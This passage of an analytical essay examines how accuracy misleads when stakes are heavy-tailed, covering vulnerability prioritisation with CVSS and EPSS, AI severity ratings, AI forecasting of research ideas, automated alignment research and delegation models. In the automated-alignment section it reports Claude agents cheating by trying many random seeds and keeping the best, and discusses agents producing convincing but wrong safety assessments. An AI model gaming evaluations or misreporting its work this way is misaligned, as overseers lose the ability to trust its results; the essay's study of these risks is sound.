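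If values follow a power law with α at or below 1, expected regret can also be infinite, in which case it can't rank assistants. Real payoffs have some upper limit, which makes the average finite, but that average would depend almost entirely on outcomes larger than any yet observed. One alternative is to compare medians. The median of the best of n draws is about m × (n / ln 2)^(1/α), where m is the minimum value, and it is finite for every α. With α = 1 and 100 draws, it is about 144 times the minimum. However, the median doesn't reflect how large the most extreme finds are.

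### When accuracy is good enough

Accuracy is sufficient when the stakes are similar across items. If every mistake costs the same amount g, then

total regret = g × number of mistakes,

and the most accurate assistant also has the lowest regret. Elmachtoub and Grigas prove a version of this, showing that for yes-or-no decisions with equal stakes, their decision loss is exactly the error rate. The stakes need not be identical, since by the covariance identity, weighting by value barely changes accuracy when values vary little. Checking whether references exist or whether data entries match their source may come close to this, provided no single error would overturn a result.

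Accuracy is also sufficient, on average, when errors are unrelated to value, however heavy the tail. An organisation can test this condition by comparing the error rate on known hits with the error rate on everything else. Detecting a small difference takes hundreds of hits, but three are enough to reveal a failure as complete as A's. A would misjudge all three every time, whereas an assistant that was wrong about 2% of items regardless of value would do so about once in 125,000 tests.

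## Security flaws: setting the threshold when a miss costs far more than a false alarm

The stakes vary greatly from one software flaw to another. No security team can fix every flaw at once, and missing one that attackers later use widely is a far worse mistake than fixing one that nobody would have attacked.

Cyentia's *A Visual Exploration of Exploitation in the Wild* examined 237,687 published flaws and found that attackers had exploited only about 6% of them. Attacks on fewer than 5% of the exploited flaws reached more than one organisation in ten, so fewer than 3 published flaws in 1,000 have seen attacks that widespread. For half of the exploited flaws, attacks never reached more than 0.02% of organisations. These figures count only detected attacks, so the true numbers are probably higher.

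### When a flaw is worth fixing

Suppose fixing a flaw costs C, and leaving it open leads to a loss L with probability p. Fixing costs C for certain, while waiting costs p × L on average. A team that wants the lowest expected cost should therefore fix the flaw when

p × L > C, or equivalently p > C / L.

With a cost (C) of 1, the threshold is 0.5% for a loss (L) of 200 and 0.01% for a loss of 10,000. The rule applies when the fix removes the whole risk and the team can afford to fix every flaw above the threshold. A team with a fixed budget should instead start with the flaws that have the highest p × L / C.

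The right threshold for fixing a flaw depends on the loss if it is exploited, which accuracy doesn't measure. Suppose 1,000 flaws each have a 1% chance of exploitation and cost 1 to fix. If we count each fix as a forecast that attackers will exploit the flaw, fixing none is about 99% accurate and fixing all is about 1% accurate. If each exploitation costs 200, fixing none leads to an expected loss of 2,000, twice the cost of fixing all. If each costs 50, the expected loss is 500 and fixing none is the better policy, although the accuracy of each policy is unchanged.

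Ranking by probability alone also puts flaws in the wrong order. A flaw with a 2% chance of causing a loss of 100 has an expected loss of 2, while one with a 0.1% chance of causing a loss of 10,000 has an expected loss of 10. The flaws with the largest potential losses need the most precise probability estimates, but telling a 0.01% chance from a 0.02% chance takes tens of thousands of cases.

### CVSS and EPSS

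The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates how severe a flaw is. An assessor judges eight properties of the flaw. Four concern how easy it is to exploit, three concern the damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability, and one records whether the damage can cross a security boundary. A fixed formula turns these judgments into a score from 0 to 10, where 7.0 to 8.9 is "high" and 9.0 or more is "critical". *Vulnerability Metrics*, the scoring guide of the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), warns that CVSS "is not a measure of risk". NVD staff assume the worst when information is missing, so a flaw published without details gets a 10.

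The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) is a machine learning model that estimates, every day, the probability that attackers will exploit a flaw within the next 30 days. Its inputs include the flaw's age, the software's vendor, online mentions, public exploit code and CVSS ratings, but it does not estimate the impact of an attack (*Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals*, 2025). The developers trained the third version on 6.4 million observed exploit attempts (*Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization*, 2023). EPSS therefore estimates something close to p, and CVSS is at best a rough guide to L.

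Three measures are standard for comparing such systems:

- Coverage is the share of exploited flaws that the system selected for fixing, which other fields call recall.
- Efficiency is the share of selected flaws that attackers exploited, which is the hit rate.
- Effort is the share of all flaws that the system selected.

Coverage divided by effort equals the enrichment factor used in drug screening. *Introducing EPSS v4*, published by Empirical Security, which develops the model, gives figures for two strategies with about the same coverage.

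| Strategy | Coverage | Effort | Efficiency | Coverage / effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix everything with CVSS 7 or higher | 74.6% | 50.7% | 6% | 1.5 |
| Fix everything above an EPSS v4 threshold | about 75% | 6% | 47% | 12 |

By this count, CVSS is only one and a half times as good as picking flaws at random. EPSS v5, the current version, came out on 15 June 2026. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* reports that v5 scored 0.633 on a measure of ranking quality, against 0.514 for v4 on the same data and about 0.025 for a random guess. The announcement doesn't give v5's coverage or efficiency.

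### An independent test on new flaws

These comparisons come from the model's makers. Martinuz and Ceravolo (2026) ran an independent one in *Ties at the Top*. They reconstructed each flaw's scores as of 30 days after publication and took the top 5% under each system. They then counted how many of those flaws entered the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue, the US cybersecurity agency CISA's list of flaws that attackers are known to have used, within the next 180 days.

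| Flaws published | Selected | Later listed | Caught by EPSS v4 | Caught by CVSS | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March to December 2025 | 1,919 of 38,368 | 40 | 16 | 5 | 21 |
| January to March 2026 | 758 of 15,141 | 11 | 3 | 4 | 6 |

In the 2025 group, EPSS caught 14 flaws that CVSS missed, and CVSS caught three that EPSS missed. If the two systems were equally good, a split this lopsided would occur only about 1% of the time. The 2026 group is too small to show which is better.

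CVSS also produced many ties, as GPT-5 did when it scored chatbot answers. So many flaws scored 9.8 that the tie-breaking rule, which favoured earlier publication, determined 1,678 of the 1,919 places on the 2025 list. Depending on how the ties were broken, the list could have caught anywhere from three to nine of the 40, still far fewer than EPSS caught.

EPSS covered 40% of the later listings in the 2025 group, compared with 75% in its makers' comparison at a similar effort. The two tests define exploitation differently, but the age of the flaws probably matters too. The makers' comparison includes old flaws that attackers have used for years, and Cyentia found that 38% of current exploitation attempts target flaws more than ten years old. Those flaws are easy to predict from past attacks, but newly published flaws, which teams most need help with, have little or no such history.

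### Every exploited flaw counts as one

Coverage, efficiency and effort all weight every flaw equally, whatever harm it does. Suppose attackers exploit 100 flaws, of which four reach 10% of organisations each and the other 96 reach 0.02% each. If each organisation that a flaw reaches counts as one attack, a system that catches the 96 and misses the four has 96% coverage but prevents less than 5% of the attacks. *EPSS Shows Strong Performance in Predicting Exploits*, a summary of the Cyentia study by its sponsor, the security company Tenable, accordingly advises against treating "exploited" as a yes-or-no label.

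The same summary shows why these measures can't set a threshold. With EPSS v3, fixing every flaw that scored 0.6 or more gave about 60% coverage and 80% efficiency. Lowering the threshold to 0.1 gave 80% coverage and 50% efficiency. Which result is better depends on how much exploitation costs relative to the fix. If the EPSS score is taken as p, a threshold of 0.1 is right when exploitation costs ten times as much as the fix, and 0.6 is right when it costs 1.7 times as much. If exploitation costs 200 times as much, the threshold should be 0.005. Low efficiency is then to be expected from a correct threshold, because 199 out of 200 fixes right at that threshold will be for flaws that nobody would have exploited.

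But the EPSS score estimates the chance that attackers will exploit a flaw anywhere, while the p in the rule is the chance that they will exploit it at a particular organisation. A flaw with a score of 10% that would reach 0.02% of organisations if exploited has a 0.002% chance of reaching a typical one. A flaw with a score of 1% that would reach 10% of organisations has a 0.1% chance, which is 50 times higher. The chance also rises with the length of the period, so a steady 0.5% chance every 30 days becomes about 6% over a year.

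Multiplying the EPSS score by the CVSS score doesn't give the expected loss. CVSS stops at 10, so a flaw with the top score is weighted only 2.5 times as heavily as one that scores 4, whereas the actual losses could differ by a factor of thousands. The loss also depends on what the affected machine does. In *Anthropic Is Right About EPSS. That Still Leaves the Hard Part*, Empirical Security accepts that EPSS has no information about which systems an organisation runs, which ones attackers can reach, or which matter most to the business. This limitation is real, though the company sells a product to address it.

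### Scores that rise after the attack

A prediction is of little use if it arrives after the attack. Netzer (2026), in *EPSS Score Is Predictive, but Late*, followed the scores of 22 of the 122 flaws that CISA added to its catalogue between October 2025 and March 2026. The median movement in the score was 121 times larger after listing than before. All 22 scores jumped on the second day after listing, which suggests that the listing or the publicity around it raised them. Attackers were exploiting at least eight of the 22 flaws before CISA listed them.

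Netzer is a marketing director at Nucleus, which sells a competing source of information about exploits. The sample is small and contains only flaws that entered the catalogue, which raises the forecaster's dilemma again.

Martinuz and Ceravolo's results show that EPSS carries some advance information. They excluded every flaw that was already in the catalogue when they took the scores, and the top 5% by score still contained eight times as many future listings as a random 5% would have. One flaw's score rose from 0.035 a week after publication to 0.638 at 30 days, and the flaw was listed more than seven weeks later. However, a listing can come well after the first attack, so even this score may have risen after exploitation began. The evidence supports acting on a high EPSS score, but not waiting because a new flaw's score is low.

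### More flaws than people can check

AI has made the choice of what to fix more urgent. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is unusually good at finding flaws, and gave selected partners access to it. Anthropic has since used this and other Claude models to search open-source software. By 2 November the models had found 37,966 candidate flaws, according to Anthropic's public dashboard (2026). Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of these and confirmed 94% as real. The software's maintainers had received 5,087 reports and fixed 629 of the flaws. Some had asked for fewer reports because they couldn't keep up, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026).

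Anthropic's *Preparing your security program for AI-accelerated offense* (2026) advises security teams to plan for ten times as many findings. It recommends fixing everything in the KEV catalogue first, then everything above a chosen EPSS threshold. This is a sensible default, and the late jump in EPSS scores matters less when flaws in the catalogue are fixed first. But a single threshold treats the loss from every remaining flaw as the same multiple of the cost of fixing it. An organisation could improve on the advice by setting a much lower threshold for its few most critical systems.

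EPSS can't sort most of the new findings, because it scores only flaws with an entry in the public CVE list. Anthropic's findings had received 230 such entries by November. Until a flaw is public, people have to decide what to check first by other means, such as the severity rating the AI model assigns.

### What 88% agreement leaves out

Those ratings look reliable on average. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that human reviewers gave the same severity rating as the model in 89% of 198 cases and a rating within one level in 98%. Anthropic's dashboard now covers 1,868 findings, with 88.0% exact agreement and 97.9% within one level.

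| Claude's rating | Reviewers: critical | Reviewers: high | Reviewers: medium | Reviewers: low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 170 | 110 | 8 | 14 |
| High | 14 | 1,079 | 23 | 12 |
| Medium | 2 | 33 | 367 | 2 |
| Low | 3 | 0 | 4 | 27 |

Someone who rated every finding "high" without reading it would have matched the reviewers' exact rating 65% of the time and been within one level 97.1% of the time. Agreement within one level is therefore almost no evidence of skill. Exact agreement is better evidence, but most of it comes from the 1,079 findings that both sides rated high.

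Reviewers upheld only 170 of Claude's 302 critical ratings, or 56%. Of the 189 findings that the reviewers considered critical, Claude had rated 14 as high and five as medium or low. A team that reviewed only what Claude rated high or critical would skip 438 findings and miss those five, so each skipped finding has about a 1.1% chance of being critical. Whether to skip them depends on how bad a miss is compared with an extra review, which the 88% agreement rate doesn't measure. If a miss is 200 times as bad, the team should review any finding with more than a 0.5% chance of being critical, which includes all 438. If a miss is 50 times as bad, the threshold rises to 2% and skipping them is reasonable.

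Even critical flaws vary widely in importance. If Claude had rated the ten most dangerous ones "low" instead of "critical", exact agreement would have fallen only from 88.0% to 87.4%.

The 88% may also be inflated. The table covers fewer than a third of the findings that outside firms have confirmed, and Anthropic prioritizes reporting severe flaws, so findings that reviewers downgraded may be less likely to appear in it. Reviewers gave a high or critical rating to 96% of the findings in the table that Claude had rated high or critical. In Anthropic's May update, they had done so for only 62% of 1,752 such findings, or 69% of those that turned out to be real flaws. The models may have improved since then, but selection could explain much of the difference.

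Later assessments of published flaws were harsher. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* describes an analysis by Echo, a software security company, of 27 flaws that had received public identifiers by late May. Mythos Preview had rated eight of them critical, and only one kept that rating after independent scoring and review by the maintainers. Of the 27 ratings, 13 were too high and one was too low. In one case the maintainers reduced a critical rating to low because an attacker would already need a privileged internal credential, the kind of condition that source code often doesn't reveal.

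Older models also tend to overrate severity. In *Narratives Mislead*, Feng, Li and Zhang (2026) tested eight language models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, on 240 bug bounty reports. The best combination of model and prompt chose the correct severity level 49.6% of the time, compared with 39.2% for always answering "medium". Every combination overrated at least 45% of the reports. Feng and colleagues point out that one plausible route to serious damage is enough to justify a high rating, whereas a low rating requires showing that no such route exists, which a report seldom does.

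Under the threshold rule, overrating a flaw is the less harmful mistake, since it usually leads to one unnecessary review. It does more harm when reviewers are scarce, because a false alarm delays a real emergency behind it in the queue. Ratings can also vary between runs. Tenable's *AI code security with Claude Mythos Preview* reports differences of up to 30% in the number of findings and their severity rankings when the company repeated the same test. Rating each flaw separately would also miss the danger of combined flaws, even if every rating were correct. Two of Anthropic's partners found that Mythos Preview could combine several low-severity flaws into a serious attack, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*.

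Anthropic's guidance on letting a model sort security alerts suggests starting with one alert rule that produces many false positives, comparing the model with a human reviewer for two weeks, and extending the model to the next rule if the agreement rate is tolerable. Starting with a single rule limits the damage, but the comparison is a weak test of whether the model catches real attacks. If the rule produces 200 alerts a day and one in 10,000 is a real intrusion, there is a 76% chance that the two weeks will contain none. In that case, a model that dismissed every alert would agree perfectly with a reviewer who made no mistakes.

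## Choosing research directions, including in AI alignment

Selective labels are also a problem in choosing research directions, because research groups seldom run the experiments they decide against. Tests of whether AI can predict which ideas will work therefore use ideas that somebody has already tried.

### Picking the better of two ideas

The usual measure is pairwise accuracy, the share of idea pairs in which the model picks the idea that later did better. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si et al., 2025) used 1,585 pairs of competing methods from AI conference papers, such as two ways of getting a chatbot to break its rules. The better method was the one that won on more of the paper's benchmarks. At least one method in each pair was newer than the model's training data, and the method descriptions left out all results.

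GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, scored about 52%. After training on 6,000 earlier pairs, and with a tool for finding related papers, it scored 77%. Wen and colleagues showed the model each pair in both orders and counted an answer as correct only if it picked the winner both times. Random guessing would score 25% if the model guessed afresh each time, or 50% if it guessed once per pair and kept its answer.

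Twenty-five specialists in language processing also judged 45 of the pairs, in panels of five. The panels' majority votes were right on 22 pairs (48.9%), and the trained model was right on 29 (64.4%). If the model and the panels made their mistakes independently, this difference isn't statistically significant. On 33 further pairs, each comparing an unpublished idea with an existing method, the model was right on 21. Random guessing would get at least 21 right about one time in 12. There is good evidence that a model can learn this task, but only weak evidence that it beats experts.

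Pairwise accuracy gives a trivial difference the same weight as a breakthrough. Suppose that in 95 of 100 pairs, the two ideas differ in value by 1 unit, and in the other five they differ by 100. A model that is right about the 95 and wrong about the five is 95% accurate, but it captures only 95 of the 595 units at stake. Tossing a coin would capture half on average. Wen and colleagues' data can't reveal such a failure, because their labels record which idea won but not by how much.

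Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, did record the gap between the two ideas' scores. They built 11,488 pairs of ideas from public leaderboards for language tasks, keeping pairs whose scores were about one, two or three standard deviations apart on their leaderboard. They trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on most of the pairs and tested it on 869 others. Again, an answer counted only if the model was right with the two ideas in either order.

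| Model | Narrow gap (494 pairs) | Medium gap (284) | Wide gap (91) | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B after training | 71% | 86% | 85% | 77% |
| GPT-5 without training | 62% | 61% | 56% | 61% |

Weighting each pair by its gap would raise the trained model's accuracy to about 80% and lower GPT-5's to about 60%. So neither model's mistakes are concentrated on the wide gaps, and GPT-5's dip there is small enough to be chance. But the widest gaps in these data are only about three times the narrowest, so the test can't show how either model would do when a breakthrough is a hundred times as valuable as the alternative.

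The trained model had also learned from other ideas on the same leaderboards. On 705 pairs from outside language processing, the best trained version scored 49% and GPT-5 scored 46%. Mule and colleagues report no human scores for comparison.

Benchmark gains are also a narrow measure of research value. A paper that opens up a new problem, or shows that a popular benchmark measures the wrong thing, could be worth more than any method on the leaderboard, but it wouldn't appear in either dataset.

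### Choosing a few experiments from many

A research group usually has many candidate experiments and can run only a few. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of choice with 2,653 real experiments on training and running AI models. Claude Opus 5 read the records of past experiments in a setting, predicted the gain from each of 16 new candidates, and picked three. Regret was the gain lost when those three picks missed the best candidate.

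In four of the five settings, Claude beat two simple statistical methods on mean error, rank correlation and regret. The exception was a search for ways to make a model produce text faster, measured in tokens (words or parts of words) per second.

| Method | Mean absolute error | Spearman's rho | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.3 | 0.88 | 2.5 |
| Ridge regression | 12.7 | 0.72 | 2.1 |
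| Nearest neighbour | 13.2 | 0.62 | 1.6 |

Ranking the three methods by regret reverses their order on the two average-case metrics. Claude's predictions were about ten times as accurate as those of the nearest-neighbour method, which copies the results of the most similar past experiments, but its picks had higher regret. All three methods still did better than random picks, which had a regret of 4.3. The test reshuffled the same 98 candidates into new pools 200 times, so misjudging one or two of the best candidates could explain the reversal. It is one exception among five, but a team that chose its method by average error would have chosen the one with the highest regret.

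### Forecasting what others will study

Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?*, asked models to produce ideas instead of judging them. In their test, IdeaForecastBench, a model reads recent papers on a machine learning topic and proposes five ideas. A second model then checks whether papers from the next three to four months carry out any of them. The test covers 52 topics at 12 monthly cutoffs.

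Working from a short summary of the literature, GPT-4.1 had at least one match in 76% of the tests, and 30% of its ideas matched. Qwen2.5-14B, a small open-weight model, did much better, with 95% and 55%, possibly because its ideas were vaguer. A model rated the ideas' generality from 0 to 12 without seeing the later papers, and Qwen's ideas averaged 6.5 while GPT-4.1's averaged 3.6. Across all the models rated, 41% of the most general ideas matched a later paper, compared with 21% of the most specific. Qwen kept its lead when Li and colleagues required a closer match, but they concluded that they couldn't tell how much of the lead reflects foresight.

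A match in IdeaForecastBench is weak evidence of an idea's value. It means only that somebody published something similar within a few months, so the benchmark rewards predicting what other researchers will do. A breakthrough that nobody else attempts in that time counts as a miss. MIRAI predicts citations, so it at least targets influential papers. IdeaForecastBench also has no human forecasters, so its results can't show whether researchers would do better.

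### Whether AI undervalues unusual work

A model could do well on all these tests and still fail mainly on unusual ideas, much as data tools steered venture capital firms towards startups resembling past ones. Wen and colleagues looked for such biases by using a language model to generate a list of features that their trained model might favour, of which they kept 289. On average, the trained model was right 81% of the time when the winning idea had the feature more strongly and 69% when it didn't. One feature was whether an idea was entirely novel rather than incremental, and the model stayed accurate even when the incremental idea won. This rules out a crude preference for novelty, but every idea in the test came from the published literature, so the result doesn't show how the model would treat an idea that reviewers had found too strange.

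Models can also recognise that an idea is new but fail to make this clear. In *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, Zyskind (2026) took 40 research questions from newly accepted conference papers that the models could not have seen in training. When asked for a yes-or-no judgment, GPT-6-Astra correctly classed 98% of the questions as unstudied. But when a researcher simply asked whether anyone had studied the question, it said plainly that the question was open in only 8% of its answers. In most of the others, it acknowledged that the question was open but described related work as having already answered most of it. The gap between the two rates was 30 to 90 percentage points in all six leading systems that Zyskind tested.

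The 98% alone proves little, because a model that called every question unstudied would score 100%. But on a mixture of studied and open questions, with the two kinds weighted equally, the six systems' yes-or-no judgments were 89% to 99% accurate. When somebody had already studied a question and the systems had the relevant paper, they also said so plainly in 88% to 100% of their ordinary answers, so their vague answers are mainly about new work.

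The closest earlier paper seems to cause the hedging. When Zyskind replaced it with one that shared only the topic, hedged answers fell from 61% to 33%. To see what effect the hedging might have, Zyskind had other AI models read the answers and advise on whether to pursue the project. They almost never advised dropping it, but 84% of the models that read an unclear answer advised having the researcher explain what was new, compared with 23% of those that read a clear one. Whether human readers would react the same way is unknown.

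Zyskind's remedy has three steps. The model first gives its yes-or-no judgment separately, then checks each cited paper against the question. A fixed template then puts the judgment first and explains what the closest paper leaves unanswered. The remedy raised GPT-6-Astra's share of clear answers from 8% to 95%. When all six systems worked from the same papers, telling them to begin with their judgment raised the share of clear answers only from 52% to 63%, while the template raised it to 92%. A funder that filters ideas with a model should therefore rely on the separate judgment rather than the tone of an ordinary answer.

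There is weak evidence that the most original ideas fare worst. In a set of older conference submissions, 58% of the ideas that reviewers had graded most novel were described as already studied in the systems' ordinary answers, compared with 28% of the least novel. But the systems also recognised 72% of the most novel ideas and only 33% of the least novel. They may have remembered the papers they were judging, so this comparison can't establish that originality caused the difference.

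Zhang and Evans (2025), in *Language Model Perplexity Predicts Scientific Surprise and Transformative Impact*, avoided this problem by using over two million papers published after the models' training data ended. They measured how unlikely each abstract was according to five open language models. If a text has N tokens and the model gave token i a probability of pᵢ, based on the tokens before it, then

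perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ).

A perplexity of 9 means the model was about as uncertain as if it had been choosing among nine equally likely tokens each time. Under one of the models, Llama-3-8B, the average for original research articles was 9.2. The average was 12.3 for papers linked to *Nature*'s list of ten people who shaped science in 2024, but it was nearly as high, at 12.1, for retracted articles.

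In the natural and social sciences, papers with high perplexity, meaning their text was more surprising to a language model, were more likely to appear in either the most prestigious 5% of journals or the least prestigious 5%. Reviewers were less confident about these papers and disagreed more. The correlation between perplexity and a journal's impact factor was as low as 0.04, so an average-case metric would barely show this pattern. A screener that rejected surprising text would remove many of the best papers along with many of the worst, which might look like an improvement to a funder that counted only failures.

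Journal prestige is an imperfect measure of value, and in the arts and humanities the least surprising papers did best. These results also don't show that a language model asked to judge surprising work would rate it lower, because perplexity is not a model's assessment of a paper. The danger is greatest with tools that measure similarity to past successes, such as the "la Caixa" Foundation's prescreening system.

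### Proposals written with AI

AI can also make research more conventional before anyone judges it. In *The Rise of Large Language Models*, Qian, Wen and colleagues (2026) used word choice to estimate how much of each US grant abstract a language model had written or revised. Their data included every proposal that two large universities submitted to the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), even the rejected ones, and all the grants that the two agencies awarded. They also measured how much each abstract's content differed from the projects the same agency had funded the year before.

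Moving from low to high AI use (the 25th to the 75th percentile) was associated with a drop in a funded project's distinctiveness of about five percentile points at NSF and four at the NIH. The comparison is between proposals from the same investigator, so the drop doesn't simply reflect conventional scientists using more AI. But scientists might use AI more often for their safer projects, in which case the AI would not be the cause.

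At the NIH, the same increase in AI use was associated with a chance of funding about four percentage points higher and about 5% more papers from funded projects, but not with a significant increase in hit papers (the most-cited 5% in their field and year). At NSF, AI use had no significant association with funding or output. According to Kellogg Insight's *AI Could Help Researchers Get Funding* (2026), the difference between the agencies remained when the researchers looked only at biomedical projects, so their different subjects don't explain it.

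Kellogg Insight says the additional papers rarely become hits, which is a stronger claim than the evidence supports. If one paper in 20 is a hit, the relative uncertainty in the number of hits is about 4.5 times that in the number of papers, so a 5% rise in hits could easily go unnoticed. The grants also began in 2023 and 2024, so their papers have had little time to collect citations. The study gives good evidence that AI use goes with more conventional proposals, but it can't yet show whether this leads to fewer breakthroughs. A funder that judged AI by success rates and paper counts would see a benefit whether or not it did.

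### Why alignment research is hard to delegate

Alignment research tries to ensure that AI systems do what people intend. A few directions may account for most of its value, because the gravest risks come from future systems more capable than the people supervising them. Many methods that work on current models may fail on such systems, so one that still worked could be worth more than all the rest combined. This argument is plausible, but there is no record of returns or citations to test it against. If safety came instead from many partial safeguards, the value would be more evenly spread. The case for a heavy tail of harm is stronger, since wrongly declaring one dangerous system safe could outweigh a long record of correct verdicts.

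Carlsmith (2025) argues in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* that people have "a real shot" at safely handing this research to AI, although there are many ways to fail. The central difficulty is checking the results. Carlsmith is most optimistic about research that people can evaluate through experiments or formal methods such as mathematical proof. Arguments about how an unprecedented system would behave are much harder to check. Carlsmith proposes automating the checkable research first, doing a huge amount of it, and using the results to help automate the rest safely.

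Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) criticise such a plan in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*. Under the plan, AI agents would build the evidence that each new generation of agents is safe, and would take over most of the research once they outperformed humans at every relevant task. Bowkis and colleagues argue that a developer could then release a misaligned system by mistake, even if no agent was covertly pursuing a goal of its own, because much of the research consists of "fuzzy tasks" that are hard to supervise and the agents could produce a safety assessment that is convincing but wrong.

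High average accuracy offers limited protection against this. Suppose a safety assessment depends on 50 separate judgments, and the agents get each one right 98% of the time. If their errors are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one judgment is wrong. If the errors come from a blind spot that all the agents share, fewer assessments will contain errors, but agents checking each other's work won't catch those errors. *Preparing for Automated Alignment* adds that early successes could make people complacent, and that they are already not very good at catching errors in what models write.

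Carlsmith's plan partly answers this worry, because experiments on checkable problems can show which methods of supervision catch errors, though not whether those methods will work where nobody knows the right answer. A reader commenting on Carlsmith's essay makes the related objection that research to make AI more capable ultimately has objective measures of success, such as revenue, and can recover from failures, whereas judgments about alignment may depend on fallible people and a serious failure may be permanent. AI might therefore speed up capabilities research more than alignment research, however hard people work on automating both.

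### Experiments with automated alignment researchers

Two experiments from 2026 show how far AI can get on alignment problems with a measurable outcome. In the first, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave nine Claude agents the problem of training a strong model with only a weaker model's judgments as a guide. This stands in for the future problem of people supervising systems more capable than themselves. The metric was the performance gap recovered:

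(student's score − weak teacher's score) / (score of a student trained on correct answers − weak teacher's score).

If the teacher scores 60%, a student trained on correct answers scores 80%, and the student trained by the teacher scores 75%, the teacher-trained student has recovered 0.75 of the gap between 60% and 80%. The task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered 0.23 of the gap. The agents recovered 0.97 in five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

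The agents could submit as many attempts as they liked and see the test score each time, so the optimizer's curse probably inflated the 0.97. In some runs they also cheated, for example by trying many random seeds and keeping the best. When Wen, Qiu and colleagues applied two of the agents' methods to mathematics and coding, the best one worked on both, but the other worked only on mathematics. They also took a method that had recovered 0.78 of the gap and tested it on a much larger production model, Claude Sonnet 4, where it gained half a percentage point, which was within the noise. The researchers suspect that they drew out the larger model's own judgments poorly, so the method may have more potential than this result suggests.

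Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* describes the second experiment, in which results carried over better. Claude agents looked for ways to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The metric was how much of the gap to a perfect benchmark score a method closed. Raising a score from 60% to 94% would close 85% of the gap. The agents closed 26% to 96%, depending on the behaviour. Their best methods also worked on benchmarks the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

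On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap on average, while proposals from six experienced safety researchers closed 20%. Anthropic acknowledges that the comparison is uneven, because only the agents could revise their methods after seeing results. In another test, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. Within 60 hours, Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released version of Opus 4.8.

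These are strong results on the problems the agents received, but both metrics average over test cases, so a rare failure would hardly change either score. Anthropic notes that some failures are so rare or so new that no benchmark for them exists. It did not test whether the improvements would last through extensive further training on other tasks.

In both experiments, people chose the problem and the measure of success. The agents chose their own methods and tended to settle on similar ones. Wen, Qiu and colleagues found that nine agents without assigned directions soon concentrated on a few approaches. When they gave each of the nine agents a different starting direction, the team improved faster and ended with a higher score. In the later experiment, 98% of the agents' proposals for reducing sycophancy used the same published technique.

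Convergence among agents does more harm when the value of research directions has a heavy tail. If that value followed a power law with α = 1.5, the best of nine independent directions would be worth about four times as much, on average, as a single direction. Nine agents pursuing the same idea lose most of that advantage. People could suggest more varied directions, but they shouldn't discard every one that looks unpromising, since the agents succeeded in many that Wen, Qiu and colleagues had expected to fail.

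## Deciding what to delegate and how to check it

Most organisations will delegate some decisions and keep others, as did the researchers who set problems for the alignment agents. Recent economic and philosophical models help to show which decisions to delegate.

### Three models of delegation

*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) models a person who can either make a decision or hand it to an agent. In the model, both maximise expected utility, but the agent may differ from the person in the accuracy of its beliefs, its goals, and its reach, meaning the options open to it.

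Trusting an agent with every possible decision is rational only under very strict conditions. Even if the agent shares the person's goals, the person must defer to its forecasts completely. If its goals may differ, they must still be almost perfectly aligned with the person's. Delegating one type of decision is much easier to justify. For yes-or-no choices, Herrmann and colleagues calculate the expected loss from mistakes as

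loss = Σ π(ω) × ∫ |g(ω)| dμ(g), with the integral taken over the choices decided wrongly in state ω,

where π(ω) is the probability of each state of the world, g(ω) is what accepting the offer g would pay in that state, and μ describes how often each offer comes up. If both would face the same choices, the person should delegate when the agent's loss is no higher than their own.

In one example, Alice can open a box that is equally likely to contain −5, 3 or 8. The average value is 2, so Alice would always open it. Before choosing, Bob can rule out one value that the box doesn't contain, but his preferences differ slightly from hers. Each of them chooses correctly two thirds of the time. But Alice loses an average of 1.75 per decision from Bob's mistakes and 1.67 from her own, because Bob sometimes leaves the 8 in the box. Alice should therefore keep the decision, even though she and Bob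 are equally accurate.

Access to more options can reverse such a result. In another example, Bob has the same goals and beliefs as Alice, but he can open five kinds of box and she can open only three. The average payoff is 1.9 for Bob and 0.67 for Alice, so Bob would be worth using even if he charged a fee of 1 per box. An assistant that reads 10,000 papers when a person can read only 200 has a similar advantage.

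*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) describes an AI that is reliable on some tasks and unreliable on others that look similar. The AI has the right answer at randomly scattered points and estimates everything in between, so its errors are largest in the middle of long gaps. Gans compares this to a bridge with alternating spans of 2 and 8 metres. The average span is 5 metres, but someone crossing the bridge spends 80% of the walk on the long spans, so the average span weighted by distance walked is 6.8 metres. Doubling the number of supports halves every span, but the walker still spends 80% of the walk on the longer ones. For the same reason, a better model can still fail in surprising places.

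In the full model, someone who can't tell where the AI is reliable should use it only if they can tolerate an average squared error of 1/(3λ), where λ is the density of known points. This is twice the error calculated from the average gap between those points. At this threshold, someone using the AI blindly gains nothing, but someone who could see which tasks were safe would get about a third of the benefit of an error-free tool. Gans recommends reporting measures of tail risk alongside averages. The case for this is even stronger if the most valuable tasks lie in the gaps, because the model weights tasks only by how often they arise.

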